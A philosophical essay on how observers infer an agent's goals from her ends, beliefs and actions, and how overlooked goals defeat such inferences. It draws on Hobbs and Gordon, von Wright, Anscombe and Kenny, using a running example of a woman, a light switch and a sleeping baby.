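# Inferring an agent's goals from its aims, beliefs and actions, and how overlooked goals overturn the inference

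## What it is to attribute a goal to an agent

To attribute a goal to an agent is to conclude that she is trying, or intends, to bring something about. People do this routinely. A driver who sees a woman stop at the kerb and look both ways infers that she wants to cross, and a host who sees a guest glance at his watch infers that he wants to leave. Philosophers study such conclusions as part of the theory of action, and psychologists study them as part of how people understand one another. Computer scientists study them because a program that plans, or helps someone else with a plan, needs rules for inferring what an agent will do from what she wants. An observer can infer what someone will do from what she wants and believes, or infer what she wants from what she does. In either case, learning one more thing about her can overturn a reasonable conclusion.

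### Ana and the switch

It is night, and Ana wants light to find her keys. She believes that flipping the switch by the door will turn on the lamp. An observer who knows this will conclude that she intends to flip the switch. Then he learns that a baby is asleep in the room and that Ana wants it to stay asleep. He should now hesitate to draw that conclusion, although everything he knew before is still true.

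The switch and the light in the example come from Hobbs and Gordon's *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, but the baby does not. The paper is an attempt to write down in first-order logic the rules people use to reason about their own and others' goals. Hobbs and Gordon want to describe inferences that ordinary people would recognise as their own, rather than how the brain produces them. Those inferences could be worth writing down even if the brain works quite differently from the rules.

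Ana is the actor, the person who has the goals and acts. The observer is whoever tries to work out what those goals are. A goal is a state of affairs or an act that an agent is set on bringing about, so Ana's goals can include both the lamp being on and flipping the switch. An end is what she wants, and a means is what she does, or thinks fit to do, to bring it about. The same thing can be both an end and a means, depending on which part of the chain is being considered. Light is the end for which Ana would flip the switch, but it is also a means to finding the keys, which she presumably wants for something too.

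A subgoal is a goal that an agent has because she believes it helps to bring about another of her goals. If Ana does come to have the goal of flipping the switch, it is a subgoal of getting light. One can usually find out what a subgoal serves by asking "Why?", a question that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used to pick out intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives the example of a cook who is asked "Why are you chopping the nuts?" and answers "Because I'm making a salad." The philosopher Candace Vogler, whose view the article sets out, would call chopping the nuts a part of making the salad and buying the watercress a means to it, but this difference hardly matters for inferring the cook's goal.

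A causal belief ties a subgoal to its end. It is the agent's belief, true or false, that one thing would cause or enable another. Hobbs and Gordon first try a rule that requires the act to actually cause the end, then replace it because people act on what they believe. If the bulb has burnt out and Ana doesn't know it, she will still go for the switch. If there is a second switch behind the curtain that she has never noticed, she will have no goal concerning it, even if it works.

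"Enable" covers steps that don't produce the end themselves but make possible the step that does. Walking to the door doesn't turn on the light, but Ana has to do it because she can't reach the switch from the sofa. *Goal Regression*, a paper on planning by the philosopher John Pollock, describes how human planners arrive at such steps. The planner thinks of an action that would achieve the goal in certain circumstances, makes getting into those circumstances a subgoal, and keeps working backwards until she reaches circumstances that already hold.

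An agent need not be a person. Hobbs and Gordon give the example of General Motors, which has the goal of selling cars and a plan for doing so that ultimately consists of what particular people and devices do. They also note that people attribute goals to trees, volcanoes and hurricanes, since anything that seems to exploit the causal structure of the world can look like a planner. In their account, an agent can have a goal without knowing it, and her belief that she has a goal is good but not conclusive evidence that she does.

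### Wanting, having a goal, intending

Wanting is the loosest of the three. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, notes that he might want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. This would not be irrational, but *intending* to do both would be. On his account, intentions are things one has settled on, parts of larger plans that coordinate what one does over time, and a plan can't serve that purpose if it cannot succeed when one's own beliefs are true. Having a goal lies between wanting and intending. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), take goals to be desires that the agent has chosen, and require that they be consistent with one another and that she believe she can achieve them. Hobbs and Gordon are more permissive. Their theory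 allows for a student who studies for the final and then goes out drinking the whole night before it, and who may be trying to achieve goals that conflict. The permissive usage suits Ana better, because when the observer hears about the baby, he learns that she has another goal as well, not that she has given up on the light.

Observers have to make these distinctions from the outside. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) give the example of Lisa, who can tell from Brian's behavior that he is thinking about marriage and wonders whether he merely wishes to propose or has decided to. They suggest that people in Lisa's position consider what the attitude is about, whether it is a result of reasoning or an input to it, and how committed the person seems. To test this, they asked students to fill in missing verbs. For "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by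 midnight", 94 percent chose a verb of desire such as "want". When the "you" was removed, so that the sentence was about the speaker's own action, 82 percent chose a verb of intention such as "plan". When Carl "___ to make a large charity donation" as a result of wanting to look generous, 97 percent chose an intention verb, compared with 43 percent when he was still uninformed about charities.

Commitment had an even stronger effect. When the woman who "___ to move to Europe" had already given notice, 84 percent of answers used an intention verb. The figure dropped to 41 percent when she was to move "next year", and to 15 percent when she was to move "some day" because it had been her childhood dream. These tests measure which English word sounds right, so they are only indirect evidence of how people use the concepts. Still, the differences are large, and they are in the direction one would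 expect if observers infer intention from what a person has already committed to the action.

Everyday English sometimes uses "intention" for a goal, though. On Malle and Knobe's account, people intend only their own acts and what those acts directly control, so someone who buys a lottery ticket "with the intention of winning the jackpot" has winning as a goal but cannot intend it. Similarly, Ana can have the goal that the room be light, but she intends, if anything, to turn on the lamp.

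### From end to means, and from action to end

The inference from end to means concludes that an actor has a certain subgoal from her end and her causal beliefs. In Ana's case it runs:

- Ana wants light.
- Ana believes that flipping the switch would give her light.
- So Ana has the goal of flipping the switch.

Logicians have tried to turn this pattern into an exact rule for subgoals. Walton's *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation* gives a similar first-person pattern as the basic form of practical inference: I have a goal; this action is a means to realise it; therefore I ought, practically speaking, to carry it out. Ana would use Walton's form to decide what to do, while the observer uses the pattern above to form a belief about her. Philosophers dispute whether practical reasoning, which ends in an intention or an action, should be judged by the same standards as theoretical reasoning,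 which ends in a belief. But Ana and the observer draw on the same knowledge of switches and lamps. Hobbs and Gordon say explicitly that an agent uses the same causal rules to plan her own actions and to infer what others are trying to do.

An observer can also reason the other way, from what someone does to what her goal is. Suppose he knows nothing about lost keys but sees Ana feel her way along the wall towards the light switch. He concludes that she wants light. Walton calls this the abductive use of practical reasoning and says it is very common in law and history. Abduction is reasoning from data to the best explanation of them. Here the observer explains the actions by linking them to a presumed goal, and since there may be several such explanations, he has to pick the most plausible. Ana might instead want to know whether the power is back on.

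When we explain an action by its goal, we claim more than that the action leads to the result. In one of Hobbs and Gordon's examples, Pat would like to meet Chris and drives to the grocery store, not knowing that Chris is shopping there. The drive helps bring the meeting about, but we wouldn't call it an attempt to meet Chris, because that is not why Pat is driving. If light is Ana's goal in reaching for the switch, she reaches for it *because* she wants light.

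### Defeasible inference

Both inferences are defeasible, meaning that each is reasonable given its premises but may have to be withdrawn if a premise is added. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term from law into philosophy in the late 1940s, pointing out that special circumstances can defeat a claim even when it meets the standard definition of a contract. Epistemologists adopted the term from him. Around 1980, researchers in artificial intelligence, who had not read the epistemologists, developed much the same idea, which they called nonmonotonic logic.

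That name describes the contrast with deduction. If every lamp in the flat runs off the mains, and the lamp by the door is in the flat, then the lamp by the door runs off the mains. The conclusion still follows if we add further premises, such as that the lamp is Swedish or that there is a baby next to it. In general, if a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion C, then Γ together with any further premise P also entails C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes deductive consequence as "monotonic" in this sense. Someone who finds a battery in the lamp by the door and rejects the conclusion must also reject one of the two original premises.

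A defeasible inference lacks this protection. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses the old example of the swans. A person who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to think that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia obliges her to take the conclusion back, yet it gives her no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. Ana's case has the same shape. The observer who hears about the baby may have to withdraw "she has the goal of flipping the switch" while he goes on believing that she wants light and that she thinks the switch would provide it. (If he had learned instead that Ana thinks the bulb is dead, he would also have dropped the conclusion, but for the duller reason that one of his premises had gone.)

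A defeater is added information that makes a defeasible conclusion unwarranted. Pollock calls it a rebutting defeater if it supports the opposite conclusion. For example, the existence of a black swan conclusively rebuts the generalisation that all swans are white. A rebutting defeater can also be weaker, as when Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. He could be mistaken, but his testimony is still a reason to believe that the generalisation is false.

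An undercutting defeater removes the support that premises give a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. Something looks red to you, so you take it to be red. Then you learn that all the light in the room is red. This gives you no reason to think the thing is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too. But you can no longer rely on how it looks, and unless you have other evidence, you don't know what colour it is.

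Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In Pollock's story, a reliable acquaintance, Simon, reports that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony, so it is again reasonable to believe that all swans are white. Likewise, the observer might hear that the baby sleeps through anything, including light, and again expect Ana to turn on the lamp. Whether learning about the baby rebuts the original conclusion or only undercuts it depends on what the observer knows about which matters more to Ana, having light or letting the baby sleep.

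### Extraneous goals

Ana's wish that the baby stay asleep is an extraneous goal, meaning a goal that the actor has, that the observer's inference left out, and that changes what should be concluded. Ana surely has dozens of other goals the observer doesn't know about, to do with her job or her teeth, but nearly all of them make no difference to the switch, so they don't count as extraneous. The term describes only the goal's relation to the inference, and the baby's sleep may matter much more to Ana than the keys do.

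No single name for this has caught on. Malle and Knobe speak of other desires that outweigh the desire to act. Someone who would like to climb a mountain on Saturday, for example, forms the intention only after asking herself whether she would rather do something else that day. Hobbs and Gordon speak of conflicting goals, and also of goals to preserve a situation, which describes the baby's sleep exactly. Walton lists multiple goals and side effects among the complications that his basic form leaves out. He also reproduces a fuller version by the philosopher Robert Audi, in which the agent must also accept the premise that there is no sufficient reason against the act. An extraneous goal can make that premise false.

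A foreseen side effect is a result that an agent expects from her act but does not act to produce. If Ana flipped the switch expecting to wake the baby, but not in order to wake it, the baby's waking would be a foreseen side effect. Ana may also know that the lamp will slightly warm the air around it, but no observer would change his opinion of her because of that. A side effect influences what she will do only if it helps or harms something else she wants.

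An extraneous goal can also mislead an observer who starts from the action. Suppose he doesn't know about the baby and sees Ana on her hands and knees in the dark, patting the carpet, a yard from a switch she knows how to use. He might conclude that light is no use to her, perhaps because she has dropped something she can only find by touch. Once he hears the baby breathing, he can return to the simpler idea that she wants light but is doing without it.

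## From an end and a causal belief to a subgoal

Hobbs and Gordon turn the inference from end to means into a general rule by writing a crude version and amending it four times. In their notation, *a* is the agent, and e₁ and e₂ are "eventualities", meaning events or states. An eventuality can be merely possible, so a formula can refer to the light being on while the room is still dark. In Ana's case, e₁ is flipping the switch and e₂ is the light being on.

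### Building the rule

The crude version, with ∧ for "and" and an arrow for "if … then", is:

goal(a, e₂) ∧ cause(e₁, e₂) → goal(a, e₁)

If an agent has a goal and something would cause it, then she has that something as a goal too. Ana wants light, flipping the switch causes light, so she wants to flip the switch. Hobbs and Gordon think this is not a bad rule, and it does work as long as people are right about what causes what. But it goes wrong over the burnt-out bulb and the switch behind the curtain, so they put the causal link inside a belief:

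goal(a, e₂) ∧ believe(a, cause(e₁, e₂)) → goal(a, e₁)

An observer who applies this rule has to leave out what he himself knows about the bulb.

This version attributes two goals to Ana without connecting them. It would be just as true if she wanted light and also wanted to flip the switch because she likes the click. Hobbs and Gordon therefore add that the one wanting causes the other:

believe(a, cause(e₁, e₂)) → cause(goal(a, e₂), goal(a, e₁))

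Writing this in first-order logic requires treating Ana's wanting light as an eventuality with its own name, so that it can be a cause. The formula then means only that if she wants light, the wanting will cause her to want to flip the switch, and it no longer implies that she does want light.

Ana's belief about the switch also contributes to her wanting to flip it. Hobbs and Gordon distinguish between the "causal complex", which is everything that has to happen or hold for an effect to occur, and the "cause", which is the member of the complex that people regard as central in the context. The other members enable the effect. Ana's belief is in the causal complex, but if someone asks her why she wants to flip the switch, she will say that she wants light and probably won't mention the belief.

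The formula contains two causal relations that run in opposite directions. Flipping the switch causes the light to be on, whereas wanting the light on causes Ana to want to flip the switch. If we add the keys, Ana wants the keys, therefore the light, and therefore the flip. When she acts, these happen in the reverse order, with the flip first, then the light, then the keys. An observer therefore needs no special knowledge of Ana's mind to make the inference. He can take what he knows about lamps, check that she believes it too, and reason from the effect she wants back to its cause.

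The next amendment records what the new goal is for:

believe(a, cause(e₁, e₂)) → cause(goal(a, e₂), goal(a, e₁)) ∧ subgoal(e₁, e₂, a)

The last term means that e₁ is a subgoal of e₂ for agent *a*. An observer who learns that Ana no longer wants light then knows which of her other goals to reconsider. Read strictly, though, the formula is too strong. Hobbs and Gordon stipulate elsewhere that if e₁ is a subgoal of e₂ for someone, she has both goals. Since the left-hand side no longer requires Ana to want light, the formula would imply that anyone who knows what a light switch does wants light, even in daylight. They presumably mean the subgoal relation to hold only when the agent has e₂ as a goal, and that condition is easy to restore.

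Walking to the door can be a subgoal of getting light because Ana only has to believe that walking there is part of a causal complex for the light. Hobbs and Gordon note that one could write a parallel series of rules for steps that enable an end without causing it.

Subgoals also form chains. If walking to the door is a subgoal of flipping the switch, and flipping the switch is a subgoal of getting light, then walking to the door is a subgoal of getting light. The lowest subgoals in a successful chain must be things the agent can do directly or things that will happen anyway. In Hobbs and Gordon's example, a car won't start, so two people push it to the top of a hill and rely on it to roll down the other side by itself.

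Hobbs and Gordon put a single goal, "thriving", at the top of every chain and let cultures and individuals decide what thriving consists of. They do this for formal convenience, so that they don't have to explain where goals come from. Such a broad goal is less helpful to an observer, since flipping the switch and letting the baby sleep would presumably both help Ana thrive. Hobbs and Gordon acknowledge that which goal takes priority is still an open question.

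### The "et cetera" condition

As it stands the rule has no exceptions, and this leads to absurd results. Ana believes that the torch in the drawer would give her light. She also believes that opening the fridge would, and that setting fire to the curtains would. According to the rule she has all of these as subgoals. Hobbs and Gordon remark that there may be many ways to bring about a goal, and that here "the mystery of the agent's free choice intervenes". Their final version has one more condition on the left:

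believe(a, cause(e₁, e₂)) ∧ etc → cause(goal(a, e₂), goal(a, e₁)) ∧ subgoal(e₁, e₂, a)

"Etc" is short for a condition that is specific to this rule and applies to a particular agent, act and end. It holds when nothing about the case is abnormal in a way that matters to the rule. So it can hold for Ana and the switch but fail for Ana and the curtains. If the baby is asleep, it may also fail for the switch.

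Hobbs and Gordon don't list what would make the condition fail, and probably no one could complete such a list. They assume that a program using their rules would reason by weighted abduction, which, roughly, lets it take an unproved condition for granted but adds a penalty for doing so. An observer who applies the rule to Ana similarly assumes that the condition holds in her case, usually without having looked for exceptions.

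The condition also doesn't distinguish between cases that an observer would want to treat differently. If Ana takes the torch, the observer was right that she would do something to get light and wrong only about what she would do. If she stays in the dark for the baby's sake, he was also wrong that she would do something to get light.

### When there is only one way

The torch causes trouble because it gives Ana a choice. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (2008), in *Inferencia práctica*, the Spanish translation of a paper he published in 1963, begins instead from cases in which the agent can't reach the end without a particular act. His example is a cold hut:

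- A wants to make the hut habitable.
- It will stay uninhabitable unless A heats it.
- So A must heat it.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "must" means. Suppose A doesn't know that the hut needs heating and thinks mending a broken window would be enough. In von Wright's view A must still heat the hut, because the conclusion means only that there is something A wants and will not get unless he heats it. On this reading the argument is strictly valid, but its conclusion is about A's situation, not his plans, and he may well go on mending the window. To predict what A will do, an observer has to add a premise about what A believes, as Hobbs and Gordon did in their second version.

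The second premise also has to be about A's own contribution. If B is going to heat the hut of his own accord, A doesn't need to heat it or get B to do so. An observer who knows that huts need heating, but doesn't know about B, will wrongly conclude that A needs to act.

When A goes through the argument himself, it needs no separate premise about his beliefs, since he can't use the second premise without accepting it. In 1963 von Wright claimed that, as a matter of logic, A will then act. If A didn't, we would have to say that he did not really want to make the hut habitable or did not think that heating it was necessary. By "act" von Wright means setting about the act, so if A tries to light the stove and finds that the matches are wet, he has still acted on his premises. If A knows that he can't light a stove, he has to reason instead that the hut will not become habitable unless he learns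 how, and that he must therefore learn.

Von Wright also allows for reluctance. Once A realises what heating the hut involves, he may do it half-heartedly and fail, force himself to do it, or give up the end. If he gives it up, he might still be pleased if the hut became warm by itself or somebody else heated it, but he no longer wants to *make* it habitable. The inference then fails because its first premise is no longer true.

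These necessities form chains much as subgoals do. If A must heat the hut, and can't heat it without chopping wood, then he must chop wood.

### Why a necessary means supports more

Ana may still want light if she leaves the switch alone, because she can use the torch. But if the switch were the only way to get light and she knew it, she would have to use it or go without. Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, explain the difference in terms of paths. If every path from the present state of the world to the desired one includes a certain action, then whichever path Ana takes will include it, so the observer doesn't need to know which one she prefers.

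He will rarely be in this position. Zwart and colleagues, who are interested in engineering, concede that hardly any design problem has a condition that is part of every solution. Even Ana, with no torch and one lamp, could wait until morning. A means that people call necessary is usually one without which the end will not *normally* come about, so a conclusion that relies on it is again defeasible.

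### Von Wright's doubts

Von Wright himself came to doubt that the act follows from the premises, even when the means is necessary. In 1971 he described an assassin who is determined to kill a tyrant, gets into the tyrant's room with a loaded pistol, and doesn't shoot. The following year he raised two more general difficulties, and *Bayesian Practical Inference* (Corradini and Galvan, 2023) quotes both. The first is that something may prevent the agent from acting. Von Wright thought this might seem serious enough to show that an action can't follow logically from premises about intentions and beliefs at all. The second is that whenever anyone uses the argument, time passes between the premises and the conclusion, which creates what he called a "rift in the logical connection".

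He had considered both in 1963. He dealt with prevention by counting an attempt as acting, but this does not cover someone who has a stroke before he can attempt anything. As for time, he allowed that A might not need to heat the hut until next week and might change his mind by then, but held that otherwise A was bound to act.

The version that he still accepted in 1972, as Zwart and colleagues report it, has a more modest conclusion:

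- X intends to make it true that E.
- X thinks that unless he does A, he will not achieve this.
- Therefore X intends to do A.

X can intend to do A even if a locked door stops him from doing it. According to the abstract of von Wright's *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972), the pattern, when it is conclusive, is a schema for understanding behaviour in terms of the intentions and beliefs we assume an agent has. It can also help to explain or predict behaviour. An observer trying to work out Ana's goals needs only the conclusion that she intends to act. If she trips over the rug on the way to the switch, he was still right about her goal.

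Zwart and colleagues argue that every successful attempt to make the inference valid has put the same attitude in the first premise and the conclusion. Von Wright uses intention for both, and they use obligation. They read "A wants to make the hut habitable" as "A has obliged herself to make the hut habitable", which lets them prove that she is obliged to heat it. They admit that this is not what "wants" ordinarily means, since wants come and go without anyone deciding on them. An observer who knows only that Ana wants light doesn't yet have a strong enough premise for the inference.

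Corradini and Galvan don't accept these doubts. They divide the inference into two steps, the first from intending the end to intending the means, and the second from that intention, together with the premise that nothing stands in the way, to the act. They think both steps are conclusive and that any apparent counterexample has a false premise. In their version of the assassin case, she is overcome by doubt at the last moment, so one can reply that she no longer has the intention. The case is harder if she hasn't changed her plans and isn't paralysed either. *Von Wright’s theory of action and the “Logical Connection Argument”* presents von Wright's view this way and, though broadly sympathetic to him, rejects this view as implausible.

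Corradini and Galvan's defence requires the premises to cover everything relevant to the act, so that nobody could add a premise that upsets the conclusion without contradicting an existing one. It also defines willing something as believing that it is the best option here and now. If Ana cares more about the baby's sleep than about her keys, then by this definition she never willed the light, and the observer's first premise was false. This use of the word is consistent, but the observer would have to know all of Ana's relevant goals before he could be sure of the premise, and if he knew them he would hardly need the inference. Corradini and Galvan accept that in practice the outcome is only probable.

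### Three kinds of means in dynamic logic

So far "sufficient" and "necessary" have had only their everyday meanings. Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2007), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, define them in propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about what programs do. A model in this logic consists of possible states of the world and of actions that lead from one state to another. An action can have several possible outcomes. If α is an action and φ is an end, then [α]φ means that φ will hold however α turns out, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ may hold after α. In a given state:

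- α is a *weakly sufficient* means to φ if doing α may bring about φ: ⟨α⟩φ.
- α is a *sufficient* means to φ if doing α is certain to bring about φ and the agent can do α: [α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤.
- α is a *necessary* means to φ if it is possible to reach φ, and every weakly sufficient means to φ involves doing α.

The symbol ⊤ stands for something that is always true, so ⟨α⟩⊤ means that α has some outcome, or that α can be done. Without this clause, every impossible action would be a sufficient means to every end, because [α]φ is trivially true when α has no outcomes.

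One action involves another if doing the first requires doing the second along the way. The steps have to come in the right order, but other things may happen in between. The formal definition also leaves out actions that contain an open choice. Otherwise "heat the hut or sing" would be a way of making the hut habitable that doesn't involve heating it, and heating would no longer be necessary.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a footrace. The starter has a pistol that holds one blank, and the race starts when the pistol goes off. She can load it and pull the trigger, but sometimes it misfires, in which case nothing changes. Suppose that the pistol is empty and the runners are waiting. Loading the pistol and then pulling the trigger is weakly sufficient to start the race. Nothing she can do is sufficient, because the pistol may misfire. Loading is necessary, and so are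 pulling the trigger and doing the two in that order. The starter can do everything necessary and still fail to start the race, for example if she loads the pistol, unloads it again and then pulls the trigger.

Suppose an observer knows that the starter wants to start the race and that she understands her pistol. If he knows only that an action is weakly sufficient, he can conclude that it is a candidate and that she has some reason to do it. He can conclude more if he has a complete list of the weakly sufficient means, because doing at least one of them is then a necessary means. In Ana's case, he could conclude that she will use the switch or the torch.

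Finding out that an action is sufficient tells him that it would work, but not that she will do it. As Hughes and colleagues point out, it isn't irrational to keep an end and pass over a means that is certain to achieve it. Someone may prefer a less certain means because the certain one has consequences she doesn't want. (Burning the curtains is a very reliable way to get light.)

If an action is necessary for the starter's end, he can conclude that she intends to do it, as long as she keeps that end and knows she can't achieve it otherwise. He can't conclude when she will do it or that the race will start. Hughes and colleagues find it striking that sufficient means are easy to define but hard to draw practical conclusions from, while it is the other way round with necessary means.

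Hughes and colleagues' definitions don't mention agents or beliefs, so an observer who uses them has to apply them to the world as the actor sees it. The definitions also count some actions as means to an end that the actions have nothing to do with. If someone starts flipping a switch just before dawn and flips it thirty times, slowly enough that the sun has risen by the time she finishes, then by the definition flipping the switch thirty times is a sufficient means to daylight. Hughes and colleagues consider also requiring that some other action would have failed to produce the end. This doesn't exclude the case, because flipping the switch once would have ended before sunrise and so failed, and they leave the problem open. Hobbs and Gordon's rule handles this case better because it depends on what the agent believes causes what, and the person flipping the switch doesn't believe that it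 causes daylight.

An action is often a means only under some condition. Pulling the trigger can start the race if the pistol is loaded, so the starter makes having a loaded pistol an intermediate end. Hughes and colleagues represent such conditions with a defeasible conditional, ψ ⇒ φ, which is true if φ holds in all the *normal* states in which ψ holds. They use a "shortsighted suitor" to show why the restriction to normal states is needed. If he had money, his sweetheart might agree to marry him, and robbing her would get him money, so he concludes that she might agree to marry him if he robbed her. Both premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise covers only the normal ways of having money, which don't include robbing her.

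An observer can make the same mistake when following a chain of subgoals. Hobbs and Gordon treat the chaining of causes as defeasible, but their rule for chaining subgoals has no exceptions. These rules are consistent because subgoals depend on what the agent believes. If the suitor is shortsighted enough to rob her in order to marry her, the robbery is a subgoal of the marriage, however badly it will go. If he is more sensible, the observer would be wrong to assume that he puts the two links together.

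### What has to hold

The observer is right that Ana has the goal of flipping the switch only if she has the end and the causal belief, and only if the several unnamed conditions covered by "et cetera" also hold.

| Condition | What must hold | How it could fail | What the observer should then conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end | Ana still wants light | She finds the keys in her pocket | She has no further reason to flip the switch |
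| The belief | She thinks the switch would give her light | She thinks the bulb has burnt out | She won't bother with the switch, even if the lamp works |
| Ability | She can flip the switch, or at least doesn't think that she can't | She knows that she can't reach it | She will look for a way to reach it, or give up on the lamp |
| Choice among several means | The switch is the only means she knows of, or the one she prefers | She remembers the torch in the drawer | She will use one or the other, and he needs her preferences to say which |
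| No interfering goal | Nothing else she wants counts decisively against flipping the switch | The baby is asleep in the room | He should wait until he knows which matters more to her |

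## How practical reasoning differs from theoretical reasoning

The observer who works through these conditions ends with a belief about Ana. Ana is thinking about the same switch, but she is deciding what to do rather than trying to find out what she will do, and her thinking ends in an intention or in flipping the switch. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether she and the observer reason in different ways, or in the same way for different purposes.

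### The practical syllogism

A syllogism is an argument such as "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; so Socrates is mortal." Aristotle thought that people can reach actions through similar reasoning. Aune's *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning* discusses Aristotle's best-known example, in which someone accepts that everything sweet must be tasted and sees that this thing is sweet. Aristotle wrote that when two beliefs lead to a theoretical conclusion, the soul has to affirm it, but when the conclusion concerns producing something, the soul has to act on it at once, as long as the person is able to and nothing prevents it.

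Nobody believes Aristotle's premise that everything sweet must be tasted, and Anscombe called it "insane". Aune suspects that Aristotle used it because of the limits of his logic, which covered only syllogisms and so forced him to express a person's aim as a statement about everything of a certain kind. If someone who wants to taste something sweet has a sweet apple and a sour lemon in front of him, "everything sweet here must be tasted" at least picks out the apple.

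*On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) adapts a more sensible example of Aristotle's: I will make a cloak; I can't make one without doing A; so I will do A. This resembles von Wright's argument about the hut, except that "I will" here expresses an intention.

Aristotle also described how people deliberate. They take an end as given and look for means to reach it. If they find several, they consider which is easiest and finest. If they find only one, they ask how to bring that means about, and they continue until they come to something they can start with. Pollock's planner works backwards in much the same way.

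### Anscombe's first view

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) held that practical reasoning has a form of its own. She complained that modern philosophers had misunderstood the practical syllogism by treating it as a proof that one ought to do something. On their reading, practical reasoning is just ordinary reasoning about action, as historical reasoning is ordinary reasoning about the past.

Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, discusses one of Anscombe's examples. A man over sixty reflects that vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripes are full of it. He sees some tripes and takes some. His beliefs entail that the dish in front of him is, in one respect, good for him. They don't entail that he will eat it, or even that eating it is a good idea, since he may be a vegetarian, or the tripes may be someone else's dinner. Yet he is clearly reasoning. In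 Anscombe's view, the conclusion of his reasoning is the action of taking some tripes, and the premises show the point of taking them.

Many philosophers prefer to say that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an intention rather than an action. Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, gives the usual argument. Suppose someone reasons her way to an intention to press a key, but is suddenly paralysed. She hasn't made a mistake in reasoning, and more reasoning wouldn't help her press it.

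Anscombe took Aristotle's account to describe an order that intentional actions have whether or not people recite such premises to themselves. She thought it would be absurd as a description of what goes through someone's mind. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps the water to fill a house's cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people inside. He knows all this without rehearsing it. If an observer asks him "Why?" about each step, his answers go from means to end, the reverse of the order in which a person reasons, as Thompson (1998) points out in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. Similarly, an observer can attribute practical reasoning to Ana even if she goes to the switch without thinking about lamps.

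### Why the want is not a premise

Anscombe also denied that an agent's want is a premise in the agent's reasoning. Suppose a farmer wants a Jersey cow, hears that the market at Hereford has good ones, and sets off. According to Anscombe, the farmer's only premise is that Hereford has good Jerseys.

Small's explanation is that what the farmer does with the fact about Hereford depends on her end. If she were trying to ruin the farm, the same fact might be her reason to stay away. Adding "I want a Jersey cow" to the premises doesn't change this, because what she does with that fact also depends on her ends. In an example that Anscombe took from the philosopher Anselm Müller, someone who wants to kill her parents goes to see a psychiatrist about it. She uses her want as a premise, but she makes the appointment because she wants to be rid of the trouble.

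Kauppinen supports the point by comparing wants with beliefs. Suppose you know that Shoshanna is about to watch a certain comedy and that she will laugh if she does. You conclude that she will laugh. Your premise is "Shoshanna will watch it", not "I believe that Shoshanna will watch it". Your belief is a fact about you and has no bearing on whether she laughs. Kauppinen argues that the intention to reach an end likewise stays in the background of practical reasoning and is not one of its premises. It motivates the agent to reason and ensures that she treats the fact that an act would help as a reason to do it.

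### The same considerations in a different use

Anscombe took back part of her earlier view in "Practical Inference", an essay on von Wright that she wrote in 1974. She now thought that the considerations and their logical relations are the same in practical and theoretical reasoning, and that the difference is mainly in how people use them. She wrote that she owed Aristotle amends for criticising him on this point.

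In her example, plants will feed on substances XYZ if these are in the soil, and plants that feed on XYZ will grow spectacularly. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can use these two facts to decide to put XYZ in the soil. Someone who finds XYZ in the soil can use the same facts to predict spectacular growth. The gardener's reasoning therefore starts from the growth, which is the other person's conclusion.

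It's unclear how much Anscombe had changed her mind. She added that practical inference has its own form, if that only means that it puts some propositions as something like commands and arranges its material differently. She also said she didn't much care whether we call it a different kind of inference. Small agrees that the use matters most but thinks she gave up too much. He thinks the difference in use also produces a difference in form, because a thought such as "if I put XYZ in the soil, the plants will feed on them" is itself practical when the gardener has it.

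### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

The philosopher Anthony Kenny tried to write down the special form of practical reasoning in a 1966 paper in *Analysis*, which was followed by a short reply from Peter Geach in the same issue. Kenny started from the fact that rules of deduction stop us from passing from truths to falsehoods. Someone deciding what to do instead needs rules that stop her from passing from a plan that will satisfy her desires to one that won't.

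Kenny called the contents of goals and plans "fiats". A proposition *p* purports to state how things are, and the corresponding fiat, *p*!, how they are to be. His main rule reverses deduction:

If *p* entails *q*, then *p*! may be inferred from *q*!.

"I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone". So an agent whose goal is to hug someone may conclude "let me hug Fred". She can also use her beliefs. If *p* together with her beliefs entails *q*, she may infer *p*! from *q*! and those beliefs.

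To apply this to Ana, let F be "Ana flips the switch" and L be "Ana has light". She has the goal L! and believes F → L. Since F and F → L together entail L, she may infer F!. In ordinary deduction, inferring F from L and F → L is a fallacy, because the light might have another source. But the step is sensible for someone looking for a way to get light. Kenny's logic therefore covers the most common kind of practical reasoning, in which the means is enough for the end but isn't the only one available.

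Suppose Ana also has the goal S, that the baby stays asleep. Her plan then has to satisfy (L ∧ S)!. If she believes that flipping the switch would wake the baby, then F and her beliefs together entail L and not S. F therefore doesn't guarantee L ∧ S, so F! no longer follows. If she believes that shading the torch with her hand would give her light and leave the baby asleep, she may infer that plan instead.

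Unlike a new premise in a deduction, a new goal can spoil an inference in Kenny's logic, because Ana's plan has to entail all her goals. New beliefs help a plan entail those goals, so they can only make more plans satisfactory. F! no longer follows even if Ana has no idea whether the light would wake the baby, since F doesn't then guarantee S. If she comes to believe that the baby sleeps through anything, F! follows again.

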